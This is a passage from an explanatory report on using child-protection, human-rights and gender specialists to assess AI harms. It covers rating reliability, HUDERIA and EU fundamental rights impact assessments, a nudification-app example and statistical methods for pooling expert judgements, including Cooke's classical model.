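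The list shows what specialists can add to a general safety test. One risk is that Advisy replies with tips on managing anxiety when a child says plainclothes police are following them. Another is that it correctly explains the right to peaceful protest to a child in a country where protesters go to prison. A third is emotional dependence, which Child Rights Connect considers especially likely because activism can cut children off from family and friends. Its safeguards include a button that closes the chat quickly and a ban on companion-style features, such as remembering the child between sessions.

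The assessment also shows that good advice depends heavily on the child's situation. Most of the American practitioners wanted chatbots to send children to a trusted adult. Advisy's developers trained it never to suggest this first when a child may be facing persecution, because the adults around the child may be in danger themselves or working with the authorities. An American school counsellor might therefore mark down a reply that a specialist in protecting activists would consider the only safe one.

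Child Rights Connect doesn't systematically rate the 25 risks for probability and severity. It comments on severity only occasionally. For example, it says that one of the most severe risks is that a child reveals threats or abuse and Advisy has no adequate way to get them help. BSR is a consultancy that helped UNICEF develop its tool, and its *Protecting Children in the Digital Environment* says that these assessments should gather input from the people affected and rank impacts by severity. The Advisy document doesn't mention consulting any children, and it doesn't rank the risks, so it would give little help to an organisation choosing which to fix with money for only three.

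Rating every risk might have drawn more attention to risk 22, which is that nobody is alerted when a child reports immediate danger. Staff check conversations every three weeks, so a message sent the day after a check could wait almost three weeks, and by then the child may have been arrested. Staff also can't see IP addresses and are forbidden to work out who wrote a message, which protects children from surveillance but makes it hard to reach one who needs help. Advisy gives such children an email address and tells them that it can't call anyone for them. Assessors using the Dutch manual would estimate how often a child in immediate danger will write to Advisy and how bad it would be if no human noticed. They would then repeat both estimates with the email address in place, and might conclude that the service needs someone on call.

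The document also gives inconsistent figures. It says staff delete conversations after 30 days in one place and after three weeks in others, which matters to a child deciding whether it is safe to write. It gives the number of languages as both "60+" and "80+".

### How far child-protection specialists agree

Specialists' ratings of replies and impact assessments are only useful if they don't depend too much on which specialists the council asked. Nobody seems to have measured this dependence properly for chatbots, and Cha and colleagues didn't collect numerical ratings. But researchers have measured it for child-protection staff's everyday decisions.

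Researchers in the Netherlands used 24 vignettes based on real cases and asked whether each child was in immediate danger. Seventy-four practitioners judged them with a standard form that lists eight threats, such as physical abuse and neglect. A "yes" to any threat means the child is judged to be in immediate danger. Another 26 experts, with an average of 16 years' experience, discussed the vignettes in seven panels without the form, and each panel had to agree on a verdict.

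The practitioners' majority verdict matched the panel's on 14 of the 24 vignettes (58%) and was the opposite on seven. On the other three, one side was undecided. This agreement is weak, because if both sides had assigned the same numbers of "safe" and "danger" verdicts at random, they would still have agreed on about 11 of the 21 vignettes where both had a clear verdict.

In six of the seven conflicts, the practitioners saw immediate danger and the panel didn't. Nobody knows the right answers, so the panels' experience doesn't prove them right. They sometimes judged a child safe because a parent was willing to change or because the child was already 16, and the researchers warn that such reasoning can lead people to underestimate danger. In the seventh case, the panel saw danger for a girl who stayed away for nights at a time, had contact with several men and owned expensive things. Most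 practitioners rated her safe, probably because the form had no line for threats connected with a child's own behaviour. Questionnaires about chatbots can also leave out a type of harm, as the severity scale without psychological harm did.

The panels also had problems. In one case, three experts had privately judged the child to be in danger, but the panel settled on "safe", the view of only one member. Staff from crisis hotlines were especially influential, and some colleagues seemed to avoid arguing with them. The hotline staff also used the word "immediate" more narrowly than the others, so a child in chronic danger could count as safe. Cancellations forced the organisers to split one panel into two pairs, and the pairs disagreed on one of their four vignettes. Four vignettes is a tiny sample, but this was the study's only direct comparison of two panels.

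To measure disagreement between individuals, Nordmo, Wilkins and Nordmo (2025), in *Unwanted variability in child welfare decision-making*, asked 49 Norwegian child-welfare workers to rate the care in ten fictional cases from 1 (severe neglect) to 9 (normal care). Reliability was 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. For some cases, the ratings looked almost like random picks from the scale. About a quarter of the variation came from some workers being stricter than others across all the cases. The rest was less predictable, because the same worker could be stricter than colleagues on one case and more lenient on another.

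Six months later, 44 workers judged the same cases by rating their concern about three to five separate matters in each, such as drug misuse or the risk of violence. The researchers averaged each worker's ratings for a case. Reliability rose only to 0.54, and the increase could easily be due to chance. Nordmo and colleagues suspect that the separate ratings were as vague as a single overall rating, because each worker still had to decide what counts as "concern". They think that combining independent judgements from several workers may be the most effective remedy, although their study didn't test it. They also point out that teams, not individuals, make the major decisions in Norway.

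### What this means for ratings of AI

A single specialist's ratings are a poor basis for comparing chatbots. Suppose one clinician rates 30 of 100 replies from the old version of the homework chatbot as dangerous, and another rates 15 of 100 replies from the new version as dangerous. The chatbot may have improved, or the second clinician may be more lenient. If both read replies from both versions, in a mixed order and without knowing which is which, a general tendency to be strict or lenient largely cancels out. But in Norway that tendency explained only about a quarter of the variation, so each reply still needs several readers.

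Splitting "How harmful is this reply?" into separate ratings for dependence, self-harm and privacy probably won't help much if each rating uses the same vague scale from 1 to 9. If points on the scale are defined by an action, such as "a professional should see this child within the week", everyone at least knows what a rating means. The Norwegian result doesn't rule out that more clearly defined parts would help.

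Specialists may also lean towards caution. Nordmo and colleagues cite British studies in which social workers' forecasts about families were close to chance and overestimated the likelihood of bad outcomes. Such caution may be reasonable in a job where a missed case can end in a child's death, but removing a child from a safe home also does serious harm. If cautious specialists also follow the Dutch manual's rule of choosing the higher rating when in doubt, they add a safety margin twice. A developer who sees the inflated ratings may make the chatbot refuse more often, which the American practitioners didn't want. It is better to ask specialists for their best estimate and decide separately how cautious to be.

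### Adults speaking for children

Specialists could agree perfectly and still be wrong about what children think. The United Nations' *Guidance Note of the Secretary-General on Child Rights Mainstreaming* (2023) calls children "experts in their own lives", and their worries can differ from those that adults choose to study. UNICEF (2026) found that a third of children in ten countries were concerned about people using AI for scams or misinformation, and a quarter feared sexually explicit deepfakes of themselves. None of the 12 scenarios in the American study covered either concern.

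Parents answering on a child's behalf may not say what the child would. Cha and colleagues cite research in which parents and children wanted different things from AI, for example on privacy. A parent may also be the source of the harm, which is a problem for features that alert an adult when a child mentions self-harm, because the alert could go to the person the child is afraid of.

Social workers and therapists don't have a parent's stake in the family, and they have seen many more children in trouble. But they mostly meet children who have been referred or have asked for help. A teenager who confides only in a chatbot may never meet one of them, so they partly have to guess what such teenagers are like. The 19 practitioners were also all based in the United States, and other countries differ in the services a chatbot can recommend and in what happens after a report.

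Asking children directly is difficult, especially those at highest risk. Researchers often need a parent's consent, which an abusive parent is unlikely to give, so these children tend to be missing. Children who do take part may hide things if they aren't sure their answers will stay confidential. Questions about abuse can also distress a child, and the interviewer may have to report any abuse the child discloses. UNICEF's *Spotlight guidance on best practices for stakeholder engagement with children in D-CRIAs* therefore identifies circumstances in which companies shouldn't engage children directly. Child-protection specialists disagree about whether to involve children in data collection early in a humanitarian emergency.

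But many useful questions don't require a child to talk about abuse. The practitioners predicted that children would stop reading a long reply and wouldn't call a hotline with a frightening name. The council could test both predictions by showing ordinary pupils a few invented conversations and asking what they would do next. Van der Hof and colleagues based their manual partly on a consultation with 10- to 17-year-olds, who complained that warnings about violent content were too small to notice. Specialists would still have to judge what happens to a child who calls the hotline. The council could ask young adults who have recently left care about experiences that are too painful or risky to ask children about, though the chatbots they used at fourteen may no longer exist.

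## Human-rights and gender specialists

A human-rights specialist who studies the city's benefit-fraud software considers every rights-holder, meaning anyone whose human rights the software may affect, and rights as different as privacy, social security and a fair hearing. A child-protection worker, by contrast, will think first of the children in the investigated families. Gender specialists, such as researchers on violence against women or staff of women's shelters, look at how a harm differs between women and men.

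### Scale, scope and reversibility

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) defines the three parts of severity more exactly. Scale is how serious the harm is for those who suffer it. Scope is how many people suffer it and for how long, taking into account how vulnerable they are. Reversibility is how fully they can return to their earlier situation or an equivalent one. Assessors judge probability separately.

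Reversing a decision doesn't always reverse the harm. A city can restore a suspended benefit within a day, but the payment won't bring back a flat the family lost during a six-week suspension. A family with savings might get through the same six weeks without lasting damage. Assessors therefore need to know about the families' circumstances before they can rate reversibility.

A specialist might rate three harms from the fraud software as follows. The first two rows use the earlier estimates for the city, and the third is a guess:

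| Harm | Scale | Scope | Reversibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An innocent family has to send in its documents again | Low: about three hours' work | 560 families a year | Full | Almost certain |
| A family wrongly loses its benefit and runs short of food | High | 14 families a year | Partial | Likely |
| A leak shows a violent man where his ex-partner lives | Very high | 1 family | None, if he attacks her | Unlikely |

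Most rights specialists would rank the paperwork as the least severe, although it affects 560 families and the leak affects one, because they reason that rights belong to individuals. The 560 families lose 1,680 hours in total, about a year's work for one person, but each loses an average of only three hours. The woman could lose her life, and the time other people save wouldn't make up for that.

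But the number of people affected has to matter at some point. If the software cost each of the 560 families a week's income, many people would hesitate to spend the whole safety budget on preventing a leak that may never happen. HUDERIA leaves this weighing to the assessors. For human rights, it suggests considering both grave effects on a few people and slight effects on many. For democracy and the rule of law, it stresses wide and lasting effects, presumably because a small loss of trust in the courts does the most damage when millions of people share it.

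Rating probability separately helps keep rare but grave harms from being overlooked. If the specialist gave each harm a single rating, the leak (very severe but unlikely) and the paperwork (mild but almost certain) might both come out as "medium". The council would then have no reason to treat them differently, though the paperwork calls for a shorter form and the leak for much stricter control of addresses. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies that can't tackle every harm at once should start with the most severe ones and those that would become irremediable if they waited. HUDERIA allows assessors to combine the four ratings with a formula, but doesn't supply one.

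### HUDERIA step by step

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union. Its Committee of Ministers approved the HUDERIA Methodology, which describes the process, on 26 February 2025. It approved the HUDERIA Model, which supplies questions and examples, on 25 February 2026. Neither is legally binding, and governments and companies may use all, some or none of the guidance. The Council of Europe does not present the Model's questions as best practice or a minimum standard. The approved Model covers only the first of the four elements in the process, and the organisation planned to add materials on stakeholder engagement later in 2026.

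The first element is the context-based risk analysis. The team describes the system and the people it may affect, then looks for risk factors, conditions that make harm more likely but don't necessarily cause it. These may concern the system's setting, its design or the way an organisation will use it. One prompt is "Is the AI system likely to be accessed by or impact upon children?" For the fraud software, other prompts would lead the council to check whether its old records reflect past discrimination, whether caseworkers know when to overrule a score, and whether another department might later use the software for something else.

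The Model also gives an example of "small" scope, a chatbot that a local charity with 60 employees uses to support survivors of domestic violence. That describes its reach fairly, but false information from the chatbot about a shelter could do a survivor very grave harm.

The team then goes through 17 areas of concern, from physical integrity to the rule of law, and makes a first estimate of severity and probability. This lets the team drop harmless systems early. It also considers what the Council of Europe calls "zero questions", such as whether existing methods would solve the problem better than AI. For example, a text message reminding families to report a change of income might prevent more wrong payments than the software would catch.

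The second element, stakeholder engagement, is optional. The team works out who may be affected, paying particular attention to people at high risk or with little say in how the system works. It then reflects on its own standpoint, sets objectives, chooses a method and consults the stakeholders. To reflect on their standpoint, team members consider whether their background, work and institution give them advantages or disadvantages, and how this influences what they notice. For example, a data scientist, a senior caseworker and a lawyer might realise that none of them has ever had to live without a salary.

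This reflection is a weak safeguard by itself, because people are bad at listing what they don't notice. It is more useful if it leads to inviting someone who has lost a benefit by mistake.

In the third element, the risk and impact assessment, the team examines how each harm could come about before rating its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. The prompts repeatedly direct the team to look beyond the average person. For scale, the team considers who would suffer the harm most acutely. For scope, it estimates each group's exposure, the share of the group that suffers the harm. It also considers effects that build up across systems. For example, if the housing office buys similar software, the same family may face two investigations in one winter.

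The fourth element is a mitigation plan, which ranks four kinds of measure in order of preference: avoid, mitigate, restore and compensate. The city could avoid wrongful suspensions by not letting a score trigger a suspension, or mitigate them by having a second caseworker check every case. It could restore a family's position by paying the arrears and getting an eviction notice withdrawn. As a last resort, it could pay compensation. The team repeats the review while the system is in use, since the software, the law and the families may change.

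HUDERIA recommends a multidisciplinary team, and a footnote lists expertise that may be relevant: human rights, privacy and data protection, data science, the management of data sets, security, AI risks, and the testing and validation of AI. The list omits gender and child welfare, though the footnote only says what expertise "may include", so a team can add both. Elsewhere, HUDERIA treats likely effects on children as a risk factor, lists sex and gender identity among the protected characteristics, and recommends gender-sensitive consultation. But a council that recruited only from the footnote would have nobody qualified to answer its questions about children and women, and those questions would probably go to the data-protection lawyer.

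### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Unlike HUDERIA, Article 27 of the EU's AI Act is law. It requires certain deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system in their work, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before using a high-risk system. It applies to public bodies and private companies that provide public services, except for AI in critical infrastructure, and to any company that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Article 27 would probably cover the fraud software, because a public authority would use it to help decide who keeps a benefit. It probably wouldn't cover the homework chatbot, unless the chatbot also graded pupils or influenced their admission to a school.

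Deployers must comply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (November 2026). The original date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law of 8 July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. One reason was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

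Under Article 27, a deployer has to describe how and how often it will use the system, who the system is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, how humans will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if a harm occurs. The article does not require the deployer to consult a specialist.

The law professor Alessandro Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, calls the design of models for assessing risks to rights the "elephant in the room" of the Act. In his view, the FRIA has to draw on established risk assessment methods, partly for scientific accuracy, and on companies' experience with human rights impact assessments. He adds that there is little experience of applying human rights impact assessments to AI.

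Mantelero later proposed his own method in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), a note for researchers who apply for EU funding and the reviewers who check their projects. The note is not official guidance, but its method is meant to match the AI Act. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the method. Assessors rate the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high, based on the probability, scale, scope and reversibility of the harm. They don't average the ratings across rights, so good data security can't make up for an unfair hearing.

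Mantelero also explains why an ordinary data-protection assessment isn't enough. Although it formally covers other rights, he found that assessors fit everything into data-protection categories and pay little attention to those rights. An assessor might record that the city stores a family's bank statements securely but never consider whether the family can challenge its score.

A sound method of this kind depends on expert judgement, because hardly any city has data on how often a risk score leads to an unfair hearing. But a "very high" that one official chose in an afternoon looks the same on a form as a "very high" that six specialists reached independently. The form should also record how confident the assessors were and how far they agreed, since neither can be inferred from the other. Six specialists may all choose "high" while admitting that they are guessing, or they may be split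 between "low" and "very high" while each is quite sure.

Many deployers would prefer a form that their own staff can fill in. The European Commission is preparing a questionnaire that follows the structure of Article 27 and is accepting public feedback until 15 January 2027. Once the questionnaire is final, deployers will have to use it and report the results to the market surveillance authority. The Commission also plans an automated version that deployers can fill in "easily". Catalonia's data protection authority already offers a free desktop tool with four risk indicators for each right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). A longer alternative is DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, which combines the data-protection and rights assessments in 64 pages.

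There is a good case for such templates. A town with 5,000 inhabitants may have no rights lawyer, and if the law demanded a panel of specialists, the town might copy the supplier's assessment. A standard form also makes it harder to skip a question and easier for the authority to compare answers. But a clerk using the form, who can say how many families will apply and which official can overrule a score, can still only guess how many eligible families will stop applying out of fear. A sensible compromise would be to mark the few questions that need a specialist and let staff answer the others. Combined templates need particular care, because data-protection questions may crowd out questions about other rights in the way Mantelero describes.

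### What gender specialists add

The same event can harm women and men differently. If the city leaks applicants' addresses, most will be annoyed, but a woman in hiding from a violent ex-partner may have to move again. An average severity rating for "applicants" would hide this difference, as well as differences in how often a harm occurs, such as the bias against women in Amsterdam's abandoned welfare software.

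Gender specialists can also suggest harms to test for. *Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence in an Era of Generative AI* (Chowdhury, 2023), written for UNESCO, describes tests of ways to abuse generative AI against women. The models produced templates for harassing messages and altered pictures to show people in situations they had not agreed to. They also produced "synthetic histories", which are invented reports and background stories that make a person look bad. A filter for insults could miss these, because a false story about a teacher's dismissal may contain no rude words. The results come from a researcher's tests, not from a panel of experts or from victims. They show what models could do in 2023 but not how often anyone used them this way.

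Police and court records are a poor guide to how often abuse happens, because many victims never report it. Skeadas (2026), in *Generative AI fuels alarming surge in intimate image abuse*, describes workshops held in Nigeria and Colombia by Humane Intelligence, an organisation Chowdhury co-founded. The 40 participants included police, regulators, counsellors, digital-safety experts and charity staff. They said that victims often don't recognise what happened to them as abuse, because online violence has come to seem normal. A victim may share a phone with the perpetrator, which makes it dangerous to look for help. Disappearing messages destroy evidence, rural police often lack the technical skills to investigate, and platforms may never answer a report. Skeadas adds that one Colombian charity received over 2,000 requests for help with intimate image abuse, twice as many as state services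 handled. Assuming that nobody asked both for help, an assessor who relied on the state's figures would have missed about two thirds of the combined requests.

The workshop findings are the judgement of specialists. These specialists know about many cases, but Skeadas doesn't list survivors among the participants or report how many participants agreed with each finding. The participants also didn't estimate what share of cases goes unreported, which a questionnaire could have asked them.

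UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, commissioned a survey in late 2025 that gathered testimony about online violence. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025) analyses answers from 641 women in 119 countries, mostly human rights defenders, activists and journalists. Seventy per cent had experienced online violence in the course of their work. Of those who answered the question about AI, 24% said that, to the best of their knowledge, AI was involved in some of the violence they had experienced. Forty-one per cent reported offline abuse, such as stalking or physical assault, that they linked to online violence.

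*Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a second report on the same survey, found that only a quarter of the women had reported online violence to the police. Among journalists, the share who had done so rose from 11% in 2020 to 22% in 2025, while the share who had experienced online violence barely changed, from 73% to 75%. Police files could therefore show twice as many victims even if the number of women attacked stayed almost the same. The attacks on each woman may also have become more frequent or more serious, which the police figures wouldn't show.

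The link to offline abuse matters when rating the severity of online abuse. A gender specialist assessing a threatening message will want to know whether the sender has the woman's address, which someone rating the wording alone would not consider. The share of women journalists who linked offline harm to online violence rose from 20% in 2020 to 42% in 2025, though the two figures come from different samples. A woman's testimony is good evidence that someone stalked her and that she connects the stalking with the online attacks. It can't show that the stalking would not have happened without those attacks, and the researchers describe the connection as perceived.

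The researchers also warn that the results don't generalise to all women. They recruited respondents through professional networks and asked them to pass the survey on, and women who had suffered attacks may have been more willing to answer. Although 210 men also took part, the headline figures cover only women, so they don't show how much worse women fare than men. The council could include the survey in its briefing pack, but a panel would still have to judge how far activists' experiences apply to, say, the city's teachers.

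Gender specialists also look for combined disadvantage, where two characteristics together put someone at a risk that neither explains alone. Suppose the city tests its fraud software on 4,000 families who have done nothing wrong:

| Main applicant | Families | Wrongly flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrant women | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Migrant men | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| Other women | 1,800 | 180 | 10% |
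| Other men | 1,800 | 212 | 12% |

The software flags 11% of all women and 11% of all men, and 12% of migrants and 11% of everyone else. An engineer who checked sex and migration status separately would find almost nothing wrong, yet the software wrongly flags one migrant woman in five. Someone has to ask for results by sex and migration status together to find this. Consequences can also combine. A woman who lives far from a police station, has poor internet access and shares a phone with her abuser faces three obstacles to getting help, and removing one may not be enough.

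### A tool that makes sexual images from photographs

Suppose the ministry asks a panel about a photo-editing app that can turn an ordinary picture of a clothed person into a sexual image. The company has added a filter to block such requests. Users make two million edits a month, and 20,000 of these are attempts to undress somebody. The filter stops 99% of the attempts, so 200 images get through. An engineer, a human-rights specialist and a gender specialist might answer the ministry's questions like this:

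| Question | Engineer | Human-rights specialist | Gender specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure? | A request that gets past the filter | A sexual image of someone who didn't consent | The image, and any blackmail, stalking or silence that follows |
| How likely is it? | 1% per attempt, or 0.01% of all edits | 200 images a month | Much higher for a woman with a persistent abuser |
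| How severe is it? | A serious breach of the app's rules | Grave for each woman and hard to reverse | Worst for women whose families, employers or ex-partners may punish them |
| What should the company do first? | Improve the filter | Remove the function | Get existing images taken down and help the women |

The engineer's figures are correct, but they describe requests. Abusers choose a particular woman and may try again and again. If an ex-boyfriend makes 50 attempts and each has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that he gets at least one image is

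$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

If an abuser learns from his failed attempts, his chances are even better. With a filter that stops 99.9% of attempts, the same calculation gives him a 5% chance of success, so the engineer's proposal would help a great deal. But the engineer needs the gender specialist to explain how abusers behave before choosing which probability to calculate.

The human-rights specialist starts with the woman in the photograph, who may never have heard of the app. To judge scale, the specialist considers the harm to her privacy and dignity, and the loss of her freedom to speak in public if shame or fear makes her withdraw. The scope is up to 200 women a month. Reversibility is poor because deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. The nearly two million harmless edits don't offset these harms. The specialist also has to consider the users' rights, and may object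 to a filter that blocks medical pictures or drawings of invented people.

Real apps have operated on a much larger scale. Posetti, Williams and colleagues cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that one app had generated over three million "nudified" images by January 2026. Even if a filter had stopped 99% of them, over 30,000 would have remained.

The survey is of limited use for judging severity in this case. Six per cent of the women, or roughly 40, said they had been the target of deepfakes or other manipulated images. Across the whole survey, 24% said they had been diagnosed with or treated for anxiety or depression linked to online violence, and 41% said they censored themselves on social media, but those two figures cover every kind of online violence, from insults to threats. Specialists who have supported women after such an image appeared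 would have to judge whether its effects are typically worse.

The three proposals are compatible. In HUDERIA's terms, removing the function avoids the harm, a better filter mitigates it, and taking down images helps restore the woman's position. The engineer would have to say whether the company can remove the function without breaking ordinary edits, such as retouching beach photos. The gender specialist could insist that a woman be able to report an image once instead of on every platform, reach a human being, and leave no trace of the report on a shared phone.

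Article 27 would be little use here because it doesn't apply to a private person who digitally undresses a classmate in a photo at home. But the Digital Omnibus also amended the AI Act to prohibit, since 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains. The ministry therefore no longer needs a panel to decide whether the risk from an app built for this purpose is acceptable.

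General-purpose image editors are harder to judge. While the law was still under negotiation, the digital-rights group AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that the ban should cover only systems that make such images easier to create, lack adequate safeguards and are not corrected after misuse. It wanted regulators to consider a system's functions, possible uses, aims and training data, and worried about side effects on open-source developers. An engineer can inspect the functions and the data, but whether a safeguard is adequate also depends on what abusers try, what happens to the women afterwards and how the company releases the model. Skeadas warns that people can download open models, retrain them for abuse and run them on their own computers, where the company's filter no longer applies. The panel should therefore give separate estimates for the app and for any downloadable version of the model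 behind it.

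## Combining the answers

Suppose five members of the council's panel have given their final probabilities that at least one pupil will need hospital treatment this year because of the chatbot's advice: 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%. The council wants a single number, and it will get anything from 5% to almost 12% depending on the formula it uses to pool the answers.

### Three ways to average

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of panellists, which gives 58%/5, or 11.6%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The third option, the geometric mean of odds, takes a little more work. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The analyst multiplies the panellists' odds together, takes the nth root (n being the number of panellists) and converts the result back into a probability:

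$$o = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n} \qquad\qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}$$

The five odds are 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.0526, 0.1111 and 0.6667. The fifth root of their product is 0.0604, which is a probability of 5.7%.

Analysts use odds here because the geometric mean of the raw probabilities gives inconsistent results. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) gives the example of two experts who answer 1% and 99%. The geometric mean of those probabilities is about 10%. The same formula also gives about 10% for the event not happening, although the two should add up to 100%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives 50% for both.

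Changing one answer at a time shows how differently the formulas behave:

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 40% | 11.6% | 5% | 5.7% |
| The 40% becomes 80% | 19.6% | 5% | 8.0% |
| The 1% becomes 0.01% | 11.4% | 5% | 2.3% |

The mean depends heavily on the highest answer but barely changes if the lowest is 0.01% instead of 1%. The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to answers near zero, and a single answer of 0% makes the result 0% regardless of the other answers. The median does not change if the highest answer rises or the lowest falls.

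The mean is the correct answer if exactly one panellist is right and nobody can tell which. The median is safest when wild answers are probably mistakes. The geometric mean of odds makes sense if the panellists have all read the same evidence with some random error, and each is as likely to double the true odds as to halve them. It is also what statisticians call "externally Bayesian", which means that updating on new evidence gives the same result before or after pooling. If a new incident report should double everyone's odds, the geometric mean rises to 10.8% either way. The mean rises to 18.2% if the analyst updates the five answers before pooling them, and to 20.8% if the analyst updates the pooled figure.

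None of these formulas can produce a number above the highest answer or below the lowest. This is a limitation when panellists hold separate evidence, like the psychiatrist and engineer whose answers of 33% and 29% should have combined to 67%.

Whether the 40% should count depends on why the panellist gave it. Another round of discussion can deal with a misreading, or with evidence that the other four haven't seen. The decision is harder if she has a coherent argument that the others neither accept nor refute. She may be right, and the council would then regret having used the median. The mean gives her view one fifth of the weight, which seems reasonable when overlooking a danger is much worse than preparing for one that never comes. The organisers should choose the formula before they see any answers.

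### Averaging ranges

Interval questions ask for lowest and highest estimates as well as a best one, and averaging the low ends and the high ends separately can also mislead. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts whose ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which looks precise but which both experts consider implausible. It is better to average the probabilities that the experts give to each possible value. The combined distribution then spans 0 to 11, which reflects how much the experts disagree.

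This matters even if the council only wants a best estimate. In one of the studies that Cooke and colleagues analysed, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their combined distribution was close to 200. Across 570 such predictions, the average of the medians was typically 1.46 times as far from the truth as the median of the combined distribution. Cooke and colleagues call this a 46% improvement, although the error shrinks by only about a third.

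### Cooke's classical model

The methods described so far give every panellist equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method for giving more weight to experts who have shown that they judge uncertainty well. He called it the classical model.

The analysts first write about ten seed questions from the experts' own field, to which the analysts know the answers and the experts don't. For each seed question and each real question, every expert gives three numbers that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

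The calibration score measures how well the seed questions bear this out. If N is the number of seed questions, p<sub>k</sub> the expected share of true answers in bin k and s<sub>k</sub> the actual share, the analysts compute

$$T = 2N \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k} \qquad\qquad C = \Pr(\chi^2_3 \ge T)$$

The score C is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly as the expert being scored, purely by chance. If an expert's ranges are too narrow, the true values will fall outside them too often and C will be close to zero.

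An expert could be well calibrated merely by giving enormous ranges, so the analysts also compute an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. For each question they take an interval slightly wider than all the experts' answers and the truth together. If r<sub>k</sub> is the share of that interval that bin k takes up, the information for the question is

$$I = \sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

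and the expert's score is the average over the seed questions. An expert's weight is proportional to C × I, but falls to zero if C is below a cut-off. To set the cut-off, the analysts try the possible values, score each resulting combination on the seed questions as though it were another expert, and keep the one with the highest product of calibration and information.

Here is how three members of the council's panel might score on ten seed questions, with invented information scores:

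| Panellist | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Weight without a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 84% |
| Counsellor | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 15% |
| Engineer | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.5% |

The engineer gave the most informative ranges, but six of the ten missed the true value. A cut-off of 0.05 would exclude her, and one just above 0.10 would leave only the psychiatrist. Calleo (2026) notes in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* that the optimised cut-off typically concentrates the weight on one or two experts. A council that recruited twelve people for their different kinds of knowledge may not want to discard the answers of ten of them.

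### Tests on new questions

Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 early studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison used the same seed questions that had determined the weights, and the same formula to measure success.

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) tested how well the method performs on questions that were not used to set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, recomputed the weights and scored the prediction for the missing question. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Later researchers applied this procedure to more studies, with one result favouring performance weights and another showing no significant difference.

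Cooke objects that removing one question at a time biases the test. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The two experts deserve equal weight, and their pooled probability of tails is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert appears four times as credible as the second, and the pooled probability of tails drops to 32%. The analyst then scores this 32% forecast against the removed tails. Every removal shifts weight away from the expert who did better on the removed question.

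Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights with 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights scored higher in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 studies, and performance weights scored higher in 42. The advantage was greatest where at least one expert was very well calibrated.

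However, performance weights win on Cooke's own score, which multiplies calibration by information, and the gain comes from information. On new questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so neither is bad, but equal weights did slightly better. Performance weights gave considerably narrower ranges. They also do somewhat better on measures that don't use Cooke's formula. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions, though these came from overlapping splits of a few dozen studies and are far from independent. In Calleo's simulations, performance weights without a cut-off reduced the error on new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights, while the optimised version gained little or nothing.

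Critics also doubt that ten seed questions can identify the better experts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. A reply, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), objects that Bolger and Rowe's evaluation did not use the extensive public data on experts' performance.

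Cooke and colleagues have since used such data to test whether the differences between experts are just luck. They shuffled the answers within each of the 49 panels 1,000 times, creating artificial experts whose answers were a random mix of the real experts' answers. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. Most panels therefore contain some experts who judge uncertainty better than others, although the researchers expect that luck could explain the differences in about one panel in five. The test can't show that an expert who does well on seed questions will do equally well on the questions the council cares about, since nobody knows those answers.

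### Why seed questions are scarce for AI harms

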